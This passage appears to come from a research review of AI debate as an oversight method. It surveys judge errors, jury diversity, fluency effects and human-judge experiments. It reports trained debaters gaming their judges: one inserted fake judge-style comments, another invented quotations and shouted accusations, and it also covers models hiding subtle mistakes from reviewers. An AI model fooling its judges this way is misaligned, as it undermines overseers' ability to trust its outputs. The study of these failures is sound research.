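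Even rare misjudgments could do a lot of damage in training. Lechner and colleagues describe learning problems in which debaters with an infallible judge can learn the right answers after at most d mistakes. If the judge gets k debates wrong, the debaters make at least on the order of d × k mistakes. With d = 20 and ten misjudged debates, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, ten wrong labels would add ten mistakes, plus a smaller term that grows with the square root of the number of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues prove that such problems exist, but not that they are typical.

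### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Under a rule that Irving calls "Bob rejection", Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

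Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. If Alice's argument needs every one of its steps, Bob rewrites one of them and wins. If she has eleven separate arguments, each sufficient and with no steps in common, he can break only ten and she wins. The rule removes the benefit of steering a debate to the judge's single weak spot, but it has a drawback similar to that of the stability condition, because honest debaters lose whenever the truth depends on a few essential steps.

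The proposal also depends on which questions are used to measure the 1% error rate. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters bring them strange questions that almost all fall in the other 1%. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions from the one that debates produce. The people running the debates can observe the questions that debates produce, but low error rates on natural questions do not guarantee low error rates on these.

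Bob's list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, Cliff says whether to reject it and is then reset, so that later events cannot influence his answers. Cliff also answers a random sample of questions to show that he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

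One commenter objected that the questions relevant to any particular dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could reject every one of them and stay within his limit. An honest Alice would then rarely win. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without the right answers to compare with. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could set ε slightly below the level at which debate stops being useful, though that value would not be based on how often judges are wrong.

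### The case for juries

Judge hacking is winning a debate by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The argument is theoretical, although Carro and colleagues have since tested several kinds of jury.

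The 300-step example shows why diversity matters. Suppose three judges each misjudge 1% of steps, and their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 0.03% of steps. A debater with 300 steps to choose from has about a 9% chance of finding one that the majority misjudges, compared with 95% against a single judge.

If all three judges misjudge the same 1% of steps, the jury gives no protection. It still gives little if they share only half of their errors, because they then all misjudge the same 0.5% of steps. A debater has at least a 78% chance of finding such a step among the 300, however many judges there are.

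*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much voting helps when errors are correlated. It implies that K judges whose errors have an average correlation r are worth only

K / [1 + (K - 1)r]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, a jury of 25 is worth about four independent judges, and no jury of any size is worth more than five. In the experiments, the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

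In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using majority votes, training judges, giving better judges more weight, and identifying questions that people cannot judge confidently. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* adds the idea of giving more weight to more confident judges. This could backfire because repetition also raises confidence, so the most confident judges may be those most influenced by repetition.

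### Whether fluency is a systematic error

Fluency pushes most people's judgments in the same direction. This causes a systematic error, one that voting cannot correct, only when it makes the wrong answer more common than the right one.

Whether that happens depends on how much the judge can check. If the dishonest side's fluency advantage is as large as the average effect of repetition, it cuts the share of judges who are right from 70% to 57%, or from 50% to 36%. In the first case, a majority of 25 independent judges is still right about three quarters of the time. In the second, the majority is right only about 7% of the time, much less often than a single judge.

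Schmidt and Heck's participants rejected most repeated falsehoods when the answer was widely known, but only about half when it was not, so a jury would do no better than chance on the lesser-known ones. These figures are averages over many statements, however, and a debater would look for the individual statements that most people get wrong.

Debate theory partly answers the argument from fluency by breaking a claim into steps and leaving the judge to decide only the last one. If that step is a sum or a multiplication, the judge can verify it, and wording should make little difference. If the judge must instead decide whether a study's sample was large enough or a risk is acceptable, they may be almost as uncertain as at the start, and fluency can then determine the verdict. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited expertise and biased judgment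 as separate obstacles to human supervision. Breaking a claim into steps addresses the lack of expertise but leaves the judge's biases in place at the last step.

A judge's bias toward certain wording may be easier to correct than a false belief. Someone who thinks that 91 is prime will think so however the question is worded. But if the wording causes the error, a reworded question is in effect a different one, so different jurors could read different neutral versions of the last step. If neither debater writes those versions, some of the systematic error would become noise, which a vote can reduce.

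To find out whether this works, researchers would have to show people the same last step in several wordings and count how often their verdicts change. UK AISI asks for roughly this kind of experiment, on how small changes in input affect debates with human participants, and knows of no earlier work on the question. *Can we trust the judge* proposes a related method from psychology, signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how much the judge generally leans towards one side.

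## What happens when one debater presents better than the other

Two copies of the same AI model should write equally well. Defenders of debate can therefore accept that wording sways judges but deny that it matters, because both sides gain equally from good presentation. If they are right, fluency will not mislead even a judge who cannot verify the last step of a debate.

A simple model shows how far this reply works:

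log-odds of a verdict for the true side = a·k + b·d

Here k is how strongly the evidence the judge can check favors the true side, and a is the weight the judge gives that evidence. The difference in presentation, d, is positive when the true side presents better and negative when the false side does, and b is the judge's sensitivity to this difference.

Suppose that presenting better raises a debater's log-odds of being chosen by 0.37, about the size of the effect that Liu and colleagues measured in their debates about detective stories. The table shows how often judges would then choose the true side.

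| What the judge can check | False side presents better | Equal presentation | True side presents better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (k = 0) | 41% | 50% | 59% |
| Some evidence | 62% | 70% | 77% |
| Strong evidence | 93% | 95% | 96% |

The reply is right that an equally skilled opponent can stop style from misleading the judge. Equal presentation makes d zero, so the judge's sensitivity to style no longer matters. But the judge still needs some evidence to do better than chance. If k is also zero, the log-odds are zero and the verdict is a coin toss. A larger jury would not help, since the majority of 25 coin tosses is right only half the time.

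### Equal skill and equal presentation

Supporters of debate expect skilled opponents to provide that evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) predicts that judges will be more accurate with more capable debaters, as long as the debaters' skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of an argument and had another model pick the one most likely to win the judge's approval. Accuracy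 rose because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. When a single AI adviser argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

The verified quotations gave the judge something to check, so k was above zero. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Their results support the equal-opponent reply only for debates that contain some evidence the judge can trust.

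Equally skilled debaters do not always present equally well. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. That lead equals 0.58 in log-odds, the same as the average effect of repetition in the Truth Effect Database. The researchers had to give each model separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers, because the same model did better when defending the right one. Win rates alone cannot show how much of that advantage came from evidence and how much from presentation.

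Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, measured how often debaters won separately from how well they argued. They recorded the opinions of four AI models on 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, then had the models debate in front of an AI judge. Models won more often when they defended an opinion they held. But when a different AI model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones that went against the debater's opinion higher, especially for clarity and relevance. If the same is true of factual questions, a model that knows the right answer may write more clearly when defending the wrong one. The questions in this study had no right answers, however, and no human rated the arguments.

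A more recent experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which judges discussed debates in panels, also hints that false positions may be more persuasive. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. But this pattern reversed in diverse panels, and the evidence comes from judges persuading one another, which may differ from how debaters persuade judges.

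### Detective stories with one side altered

Liu and colleagues deliberately gave one side a different style in debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party, and the culprit is a guest whose pointed heels dent the thick carpet. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, in that story a colonel with large pockets in his baggy suit. Each debater gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal.

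For each story, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 altered versions, making 68 debates in all. They rewrote the argument and rebuttal of one side in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to its opening reason and measures everything else against it.
- **Fallacies:** the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as presenting two explanations as the only possible ones.
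- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in technical terms, so that a small discrepancy about time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Length:** the debater adds another reason for the accusation, with supporting facts.

The altered side accused the culprit in half of these versions and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they chose the right side.

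When the researchers altered the side that spoke first, 67% of judges chose that side. When they altered the side that spoke second, 50% chose the first speaker. The average shift towards the altered side was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), about half of this 17-point gap. In log-odds the shift is 0.37, a little under two thirds of the average effect of repetition in the Truth Effect Database. The estimates for the four alterations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Each is based on fewer than 80 judges, and none is statistically significant by itself.

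In the ordinary debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, a larger share than when the researchers had altered that speaker's text to make it more persuasive. Taken at face value, the alterations helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so chance may explain the high figure. The confidence interval also accounts for differences between judges but not between stories, and with four stories it is hard to say how well the result would apply to others.

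### A debate that told judges almost nothing

Across all the debates, 63% of judges were right when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, about 52% were right, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Even in the ordinary debates, only about 51% were right.

The equation shows roughly what influenced them. A share of 63% corresponds to log-odds of 0.53, and 41% to -0.36. If speaking first helps either side equally, its effect is half the difference between the two log-odds, or 0.45. The remaining effect, their average of 0.08, is that of the checkable evidence. By these estimates, speaking first and altered presentation would each have counted for more than four times as much as the evidence.

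That calculation assumes that the difference between 63% and 41% comes from speaking order, which is uncertain. The true side always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two, so some of the difference may come from how hard the stories were. Votes on the website that published the stories help to assess this, because those readers had the full text.

| Story | Order of the true side | Debate judges who were right | Readers who called the culprit guilty |
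|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 82% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 58% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 88% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 66% |

The figures for debate judges cover only the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analyzed. The readers chose to take part and voted on each suspect separately, so the last two columns are not directly comparable. Still, readers did not find the last two stories harder than the first two, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the AI debaters may have argued the true side less well in the last two stories.

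In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favored whoever spoke second when debaters took turns, so speaking first is not always an advantage. Researchers can avoid guessing which way a judge leans by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the judge their arguments in both orders.

Recognizing the altered side seemed to protect judges from its influence. After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias, and 88 of the 297 who had read an altered debate correctly named the altered side. These 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But some of them may have called a side biased simply because they had already rejected it. Nearly half of the people who judged unaltered debates also reported noticing bias.

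However, the 88 were about as accurate as the others (52% against 51%). The equation predicts this when k is close to zero. Ignoring style removes b·d, but a judge who has nothing to check can then only guess. Confidence didn't indicate accuracy either, since fewer than half of the judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right.

Some judges did find useful evidence. In the necklace debates, 29 of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. But this may depend on the story, because in the quarterback debates, judges who relied on physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest. Across the altered debates, people who cited physical evidence chose the altered side about as often as people who did not.

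### What the experiment leaves open

The shift of 8.6 points measures the effect of jargon and wordiness that Liu and colleagues had selected for persuasiveness. They tested each altered debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The shift is therefore a poor guide to everyday writing but a better guide to trained debaters, since training also selects for what persuades a judge.

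Some alterations also changed the content. The longer version added another reason and new facts, and a judge who responds to more evidence is not making a mistake. Anchoring changed which reason the debater stressed. Jargon came closest to changing only the style, but it probably made the text harder to read. None of the four alterations was designed to make an argument easier to read, so the experiment is evidence about presentation in general rather than fluency in particular.

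The opponents also had no chance to respond to the devices, because the researchers isolated each alteration by leaving the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the ordinary debate. An opponent could not object that a technical term meant nothing or that an argument offered a false choice. In a real debate, such objections might reduce the effect, and the equal-opponent reply relies partly on them.

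The experiment's main limitation is that no group of judges could check the story. Testing the first premise of the argument from fluency requires comparing judges who have the relevant knowledge with judges who do not. The experiment shows that presentation can influence people who cannot verify the facts, but it cannot show that being unable to verify them made these people more susceptible.

### An experiment that varies fluency and access to the facts

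A direct test would vary both how easy the speeches are to read and whether the judge can check them against the source text. Researchers would start with debates over questions about stories or documents, where the answers are known, and write an easy and an awkward version of every speech. Independent readers would confirm that the two versions make the same claims and differ in how easy they are to read. The easy version would go to the true side in half of the debates and to the false side in the other half. Half of the judges would receive the source text along with the debate. Researchers would assign the judges at random and present every debate in both speaking orders.

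Khan and colleagues already have suitable stories and questions. They compared AI judges that had the full text with others that had only the question and the possible answers, but they did not vary how fluently the debaters' arguments were written.

The table shows what the proposed experiment might find, assuming that better wording for one side adds 0.37 to the log-odds that judges without the text choose that side, and that judges with the text would be right 90% of the time if both sides were equally well worded.

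| Judges | Right when the false side reads better | Right when the true side reads better |
|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 41% | 59% |
| With the text, equally sensitive to wording | 86% | 93% |
| With the text, half as sensitive | 88% | 92% |
| With the text, not sensitive at all | 90% | 90% |

In every case, wording changes fewer verdicts when judges have the text. That alone would support the first premise, if the premise is only about verdicts. Whether knowledge also makes judges less sensitive to wording has to be inferred from much smaller differences between the last three rows.

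The experiment would therefore need roughly 1,750 independent judgments in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that the text removes all sensitivity, and about 7,000 to have the same chance of detecting that it halves sensitivity. If judges were given only some of the relevant passages, so that about 75% of judges would be right, the 7,000 would fall to about 4,400. This design would also be closer to a real debate, in which judges can usually check some things but not everything.

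Another version could let opponents rewrite their replies after seeing the other side's wording. If the wording then no longer affected judges who didn't have the text, that would support the equal-opponent reply. Those judges' accuracy would still depend on what the opponent's replies let them check.

### Whether training would find these advantages

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use. A debater trained to win would have to discover them, and it has more reason to do so when judges cannot check its claims. In the equation, if the judges are evenly split, presenting well enough to add 0.1 to the log-odds of winning raises a debater's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. If the evidence already decides 95% of verdicts one way, the same improvement adds only about half a point. Training on questions that judges cannot check would therefore reward presentation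 about five times as strongly as training on questions where the evidence is that decisive.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that carry out safety research. If people reward research that looks correct, training removes the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the kind that reviewers are least likely to catch.

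For example, suppose a model makes 90 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 82 of the 100. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 9 obvious and 9 subtle mistakes remain. The number of uncaught mistakes falls from 18 to 9, but reviewers now catch only half of the model's mistakes, down from 82%. The number of uncaught mistakes would rise only if the model also learned new ways to hide them, which Bowkis and colleagues think could happen under continued training.

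They give no experimental evidence for their argument, which does not account for an opponent who looks for mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested the effect of adding such an opponent. They trained a language model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, one player, Alice, wrote a solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, criticized the solution before the judge decided, and gained whatever share of the reward Alice lost. The same model played both parts. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

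Without an opponent, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments made to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these fake comments. With Bob as an opponent, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's later solutions did not use the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when a program rewarded her directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

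The comparison is not perfectly even, because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate and only about half of that training went into Alice's solutions. These differences may partly explain why she was slower to learn how to fool the judge, but they are less likely to explain her higher peak accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can make it harder to win by fooling a judge, at least in mathematics.

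It also shows why equal skill does not stop presentation from deciding a debate. Alice and Bob were the same model, but in early trials Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long answers. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words. At 150 words, he used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. The limits also left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

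The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in capital letters, and he easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge, even though she too began to use capital letters and accusations.

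The ability to fool the judge also seems to generalize better than mathematical ability. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to earn the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while each problem may need different mathematics. A debater could therefore learn a persuasive style on easy questions and use it on questions where nobody can check the answer.

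Learning to persuade the judge of the truth was harder. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. He made slow progress, although another test had shown that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either would make it harder for an honest debater to convince the judge of what it knows.

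In another 2026 training experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, debate made solutions more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge. Training can therefore improve the answers while making the judge's verdicts less trustworthy.

All these trained debaters faced AI judges. Human judges may not share the AI judges' preference for long answers or be fooled by a comment written to look like their own, but they have weaknesses that an AI judge lacks. The word limit worked because the researchers had noticed that the judge favored long answers, and they could count the words. Ease of reading is harder to equalize because researchers would first need a reliable measure of how smooth each argument seems to the judge.

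## How accurate non-expert judges are after a debate

The third premise of the argument from fluency is that a debate does not give judges enough of the knowledge they lack. Researchers can test this by asking people a question they cannot answer, showing them a debate about it and asking again. If the premise is true, people should do little better than guess after the debate. This happened in the debates about detective stories, where about 52% of judges were right.

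Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In the usual design, the adviser must defend the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

### Stories that only the debaters had read

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published the first results, from two experiments in which people argued about hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates helped the judges find the right answer.

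A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear gain. Nineteen people at New York University, including 12 members of its debating team, served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

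In 91% of cases, these judges started out nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They were right after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous, so the researchers estimated the highest achievable score at about 92.5%. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated quotations. It was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant defending the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person was.

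Khan and colleagues then found an advantage for debate when they used AI debaters they had made more persuasive. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. With only the question and two possible answers, the judges were right 60% of the time. This rose to 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

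The third premise is false for questions of this kind. An increase from 50% to 84% is a shift of about 1.7 in log-odds, nearly three times the average effect of repetition in the Truth Effect Database.

Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes. Their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in the debates between people, each of which could have several causes. They attributed two to rhetoric and style and three to superficial behavior by the debaters. More often, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence (11 cases) or the judge had missed a clear argument (9 cases). In six cases, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply, which may help explain why very short debates had not worked in 2022.

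The small number of errors attributed to style is only weak evidence that fluency did little harm. Someone reading a transcript can see that showy language persuaded a judge, but not that the judge found one argument slightly easier to follow. If that difference led to a wrong verdict, the researchers might well have recorded the error as inattention.

### What a verified quotation gives the judge

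A verified quotation lets a judge check a claim about a story they have not read. Suppose a debater says that the captain in the story is lying about his cargo. Without a quotation, the judge can only decide whether to believe the debater. If the debater quotes the captain admitting the lie, and the software confirms that the quotation appears in the story, the judge only has to understand the quotation.

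A verified quotation can still mislead a judge who doesn't see its context. The captain may be joking, for example, and the next line may make that clear. In a debate, the opponent can quote that line, but in a consultancy the judge will see it only if they think to ask. This was the main weakness of consultancy in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where 52% of the mistakes involved a judge who failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

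Khan and colleagues tested debates without quotations, but only with AI judges. Accuracy fell when the debaters could write arguments but not quote, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher when the debaters could only quote than when they could do both, so their own prose helped the wrong side even when the judge also had genuine evidence. This result is closely relevant to the argument from fluency, though the prose contained false reasoning as well as persuasive wording. Nobody has repeated the comparison with human judges.

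The judges' ignorance in the hidden-story experiments was also unusually easy to remedy, because they could have learned everything the debaters knew by reading a short story. They had no trouble understanding the passages they saw, whereas someone judging a claim in a superhuman domain may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

### Unfamiliar science with no hidden text

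In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate gave little advantage over answering directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, but their judges were AI models. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters had no verified quotations.

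The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The table shows the results for the two simplest conditions. The numbers of people who changed their answers are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
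|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

The increase in accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. If people had just been guessing again, both groups would have been equally likely to change. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so the consultant was about as likely to talk someone out of a right answer as out of a wrong one.

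*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result for persuasion by a single AI system. The system's arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their first answer. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. An uninformed person facing one AI advocate therefore seems to have little protection, which makes the opponent in a debate more important.

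The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive than the increase, because with 92 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. This group also started with unusually low accuracy. Participants in two other conditions read the same kind of debate before discussing it with anyone. When they are included, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48% to 59%, with an interval from about 53% to 64%. Debate therefore improved accuracy by about ten percentage points rather than sixteen, and four in ten judges were still wrong afterward.

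Accuracy depended heavily on what people believed beforehand. Carro and colleagues first asked each person about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the debate condition, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the false general belief, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. Among those with the true belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

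The statements were also structurally simple. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. A judge needs no long chain of reasoning to choose between them. In one debate about this pair, the honest side mentioned Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and a judge who remembered it could then reject the false statement. Debate may therefore have worked partly by reminding judges of things they already knew, which it could not do for a claim that is new to everyone. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

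### Judges who already have an opinion

Pandemic claims are a harder test in one respect, because many people have firm views about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical views. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

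Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both judges with mainstream views and skeptics. Consultancy reduced the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%, while the skeptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%.

A single AI consultant, arguing without an opponent, often talked judges out of the right answer. In 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Adding an opponent reduced this harm. Among people with mainstream views who started out right, about 13% changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy, even though half of the consultants were defending the truth.

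These judges' starting accuracy shows that they already had some knowledge, and the claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct mistaken opinions than that it can replace missing knowledge.

### Unsure judges and confident verdicts

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people with little confidence in their first answer gained about four percentage points more from a debate than the others did, but the difference was not statistically significant under any of the ways the researchers divided the group (p > 0.15). So far, the evidence points against the idea that unsure judges gain least from a debate, which one might expect if people who lack knowledge are especially exposed to fluency.

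Rahman and colleagues found that judges whose initial confidence was 40% or lower were right 76.7% of the time after a debate, compared with 56.4% after a consultancy (p = 0.02). After debates, these judges did at least as well as more confident judges, who were right between 67% and 71% of the time. But the published percentages imply that only 30 debates had judges this unsure.

These results count against the stronger idea that unsure judges are too easily swayed for debate to help them, but they don't refute the first premise. Someone with few fixed opinions should respond more to everything in a debate, including good arguments, and so could gain more on average while still being easier to sway with good prose. Low confidence is also only a rough sign of limited knowledge.

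Judges' more confident verdicts after a debate tend to be more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but this excluded nearly three quarters of the verdicts. In the static debates of Khan and colleagues, verdicts with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate and covered 65% of the questions.

Confidence is a worse guide to accuracy after a consultancy than after a debate. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultants raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Their judges scored 0.335 after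 consultancies, worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debates.

Very confident judges were overconfident even after debates. In the study by Michael and colleagues, when judges gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being correct after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time. None of these studies measured whether smooth wording raised judges' confidence, as repetition does in the trivia experiments.

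### Votes and discussions among human judges

To see how much voting helps, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their answers. The people in a group did not know about one another. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

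If three independent judges are each right 59% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time, so the 62.5% is about what we would expect. Weighting by confidence changed the result in favor of the truth in only two more groups out of 72, too few to show that it is the better method.

Voting did not overcome mistakes that most of a group shared. In groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the majority was right 41.7% of the time after the debate (44.4% with weighting). Where most had started with the true belief, it was right 83.3% of the time (86.1% with weighting). This fits the theoretical argument for choosing diverse juries.

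Discussing the debate did not help either. In another condition, groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When people discussed it with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which may well be due to chance.

### Comparing debate with trusting the AI system

A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy for debate to beat, but in practice an AI system would usually give the answer it thought best. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) use the term "open consultancy" for letting the AI choose its own answer. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with another method than with open consultancy from a leading AI model.

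In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then had about 20 minutes to do research online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The people without suggestions were right 74% of the time, and those with suggestions 73%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted every answer would have done just as well.

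Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. The result also supports the second premise, since laypeople with time and internet access still could not reliably check specialist claims.

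A debate might help by presenting the contradicting evidence that people failed to find. Recchia and colleagues tested only a very short version, with one AI argument for each answer and no further turns, in an earlier experiment with 192 people. The model, an older one, was right 75% of the time by itself. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time.

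Even so, trusting the AI system is not a substitute for supervising it. People who accept every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will score 95% but catch none of its mistakes. Good supervision depends on how often judges reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones, which overall accuracy does not measure.

### When the judges are AI models

Results with AI judges are more mixed and don't reliably predict how people will do. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges who couldn't read the stories were right 48% of the time unaided, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. On the science topics used by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that decline could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they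 had less room to improve than people did.

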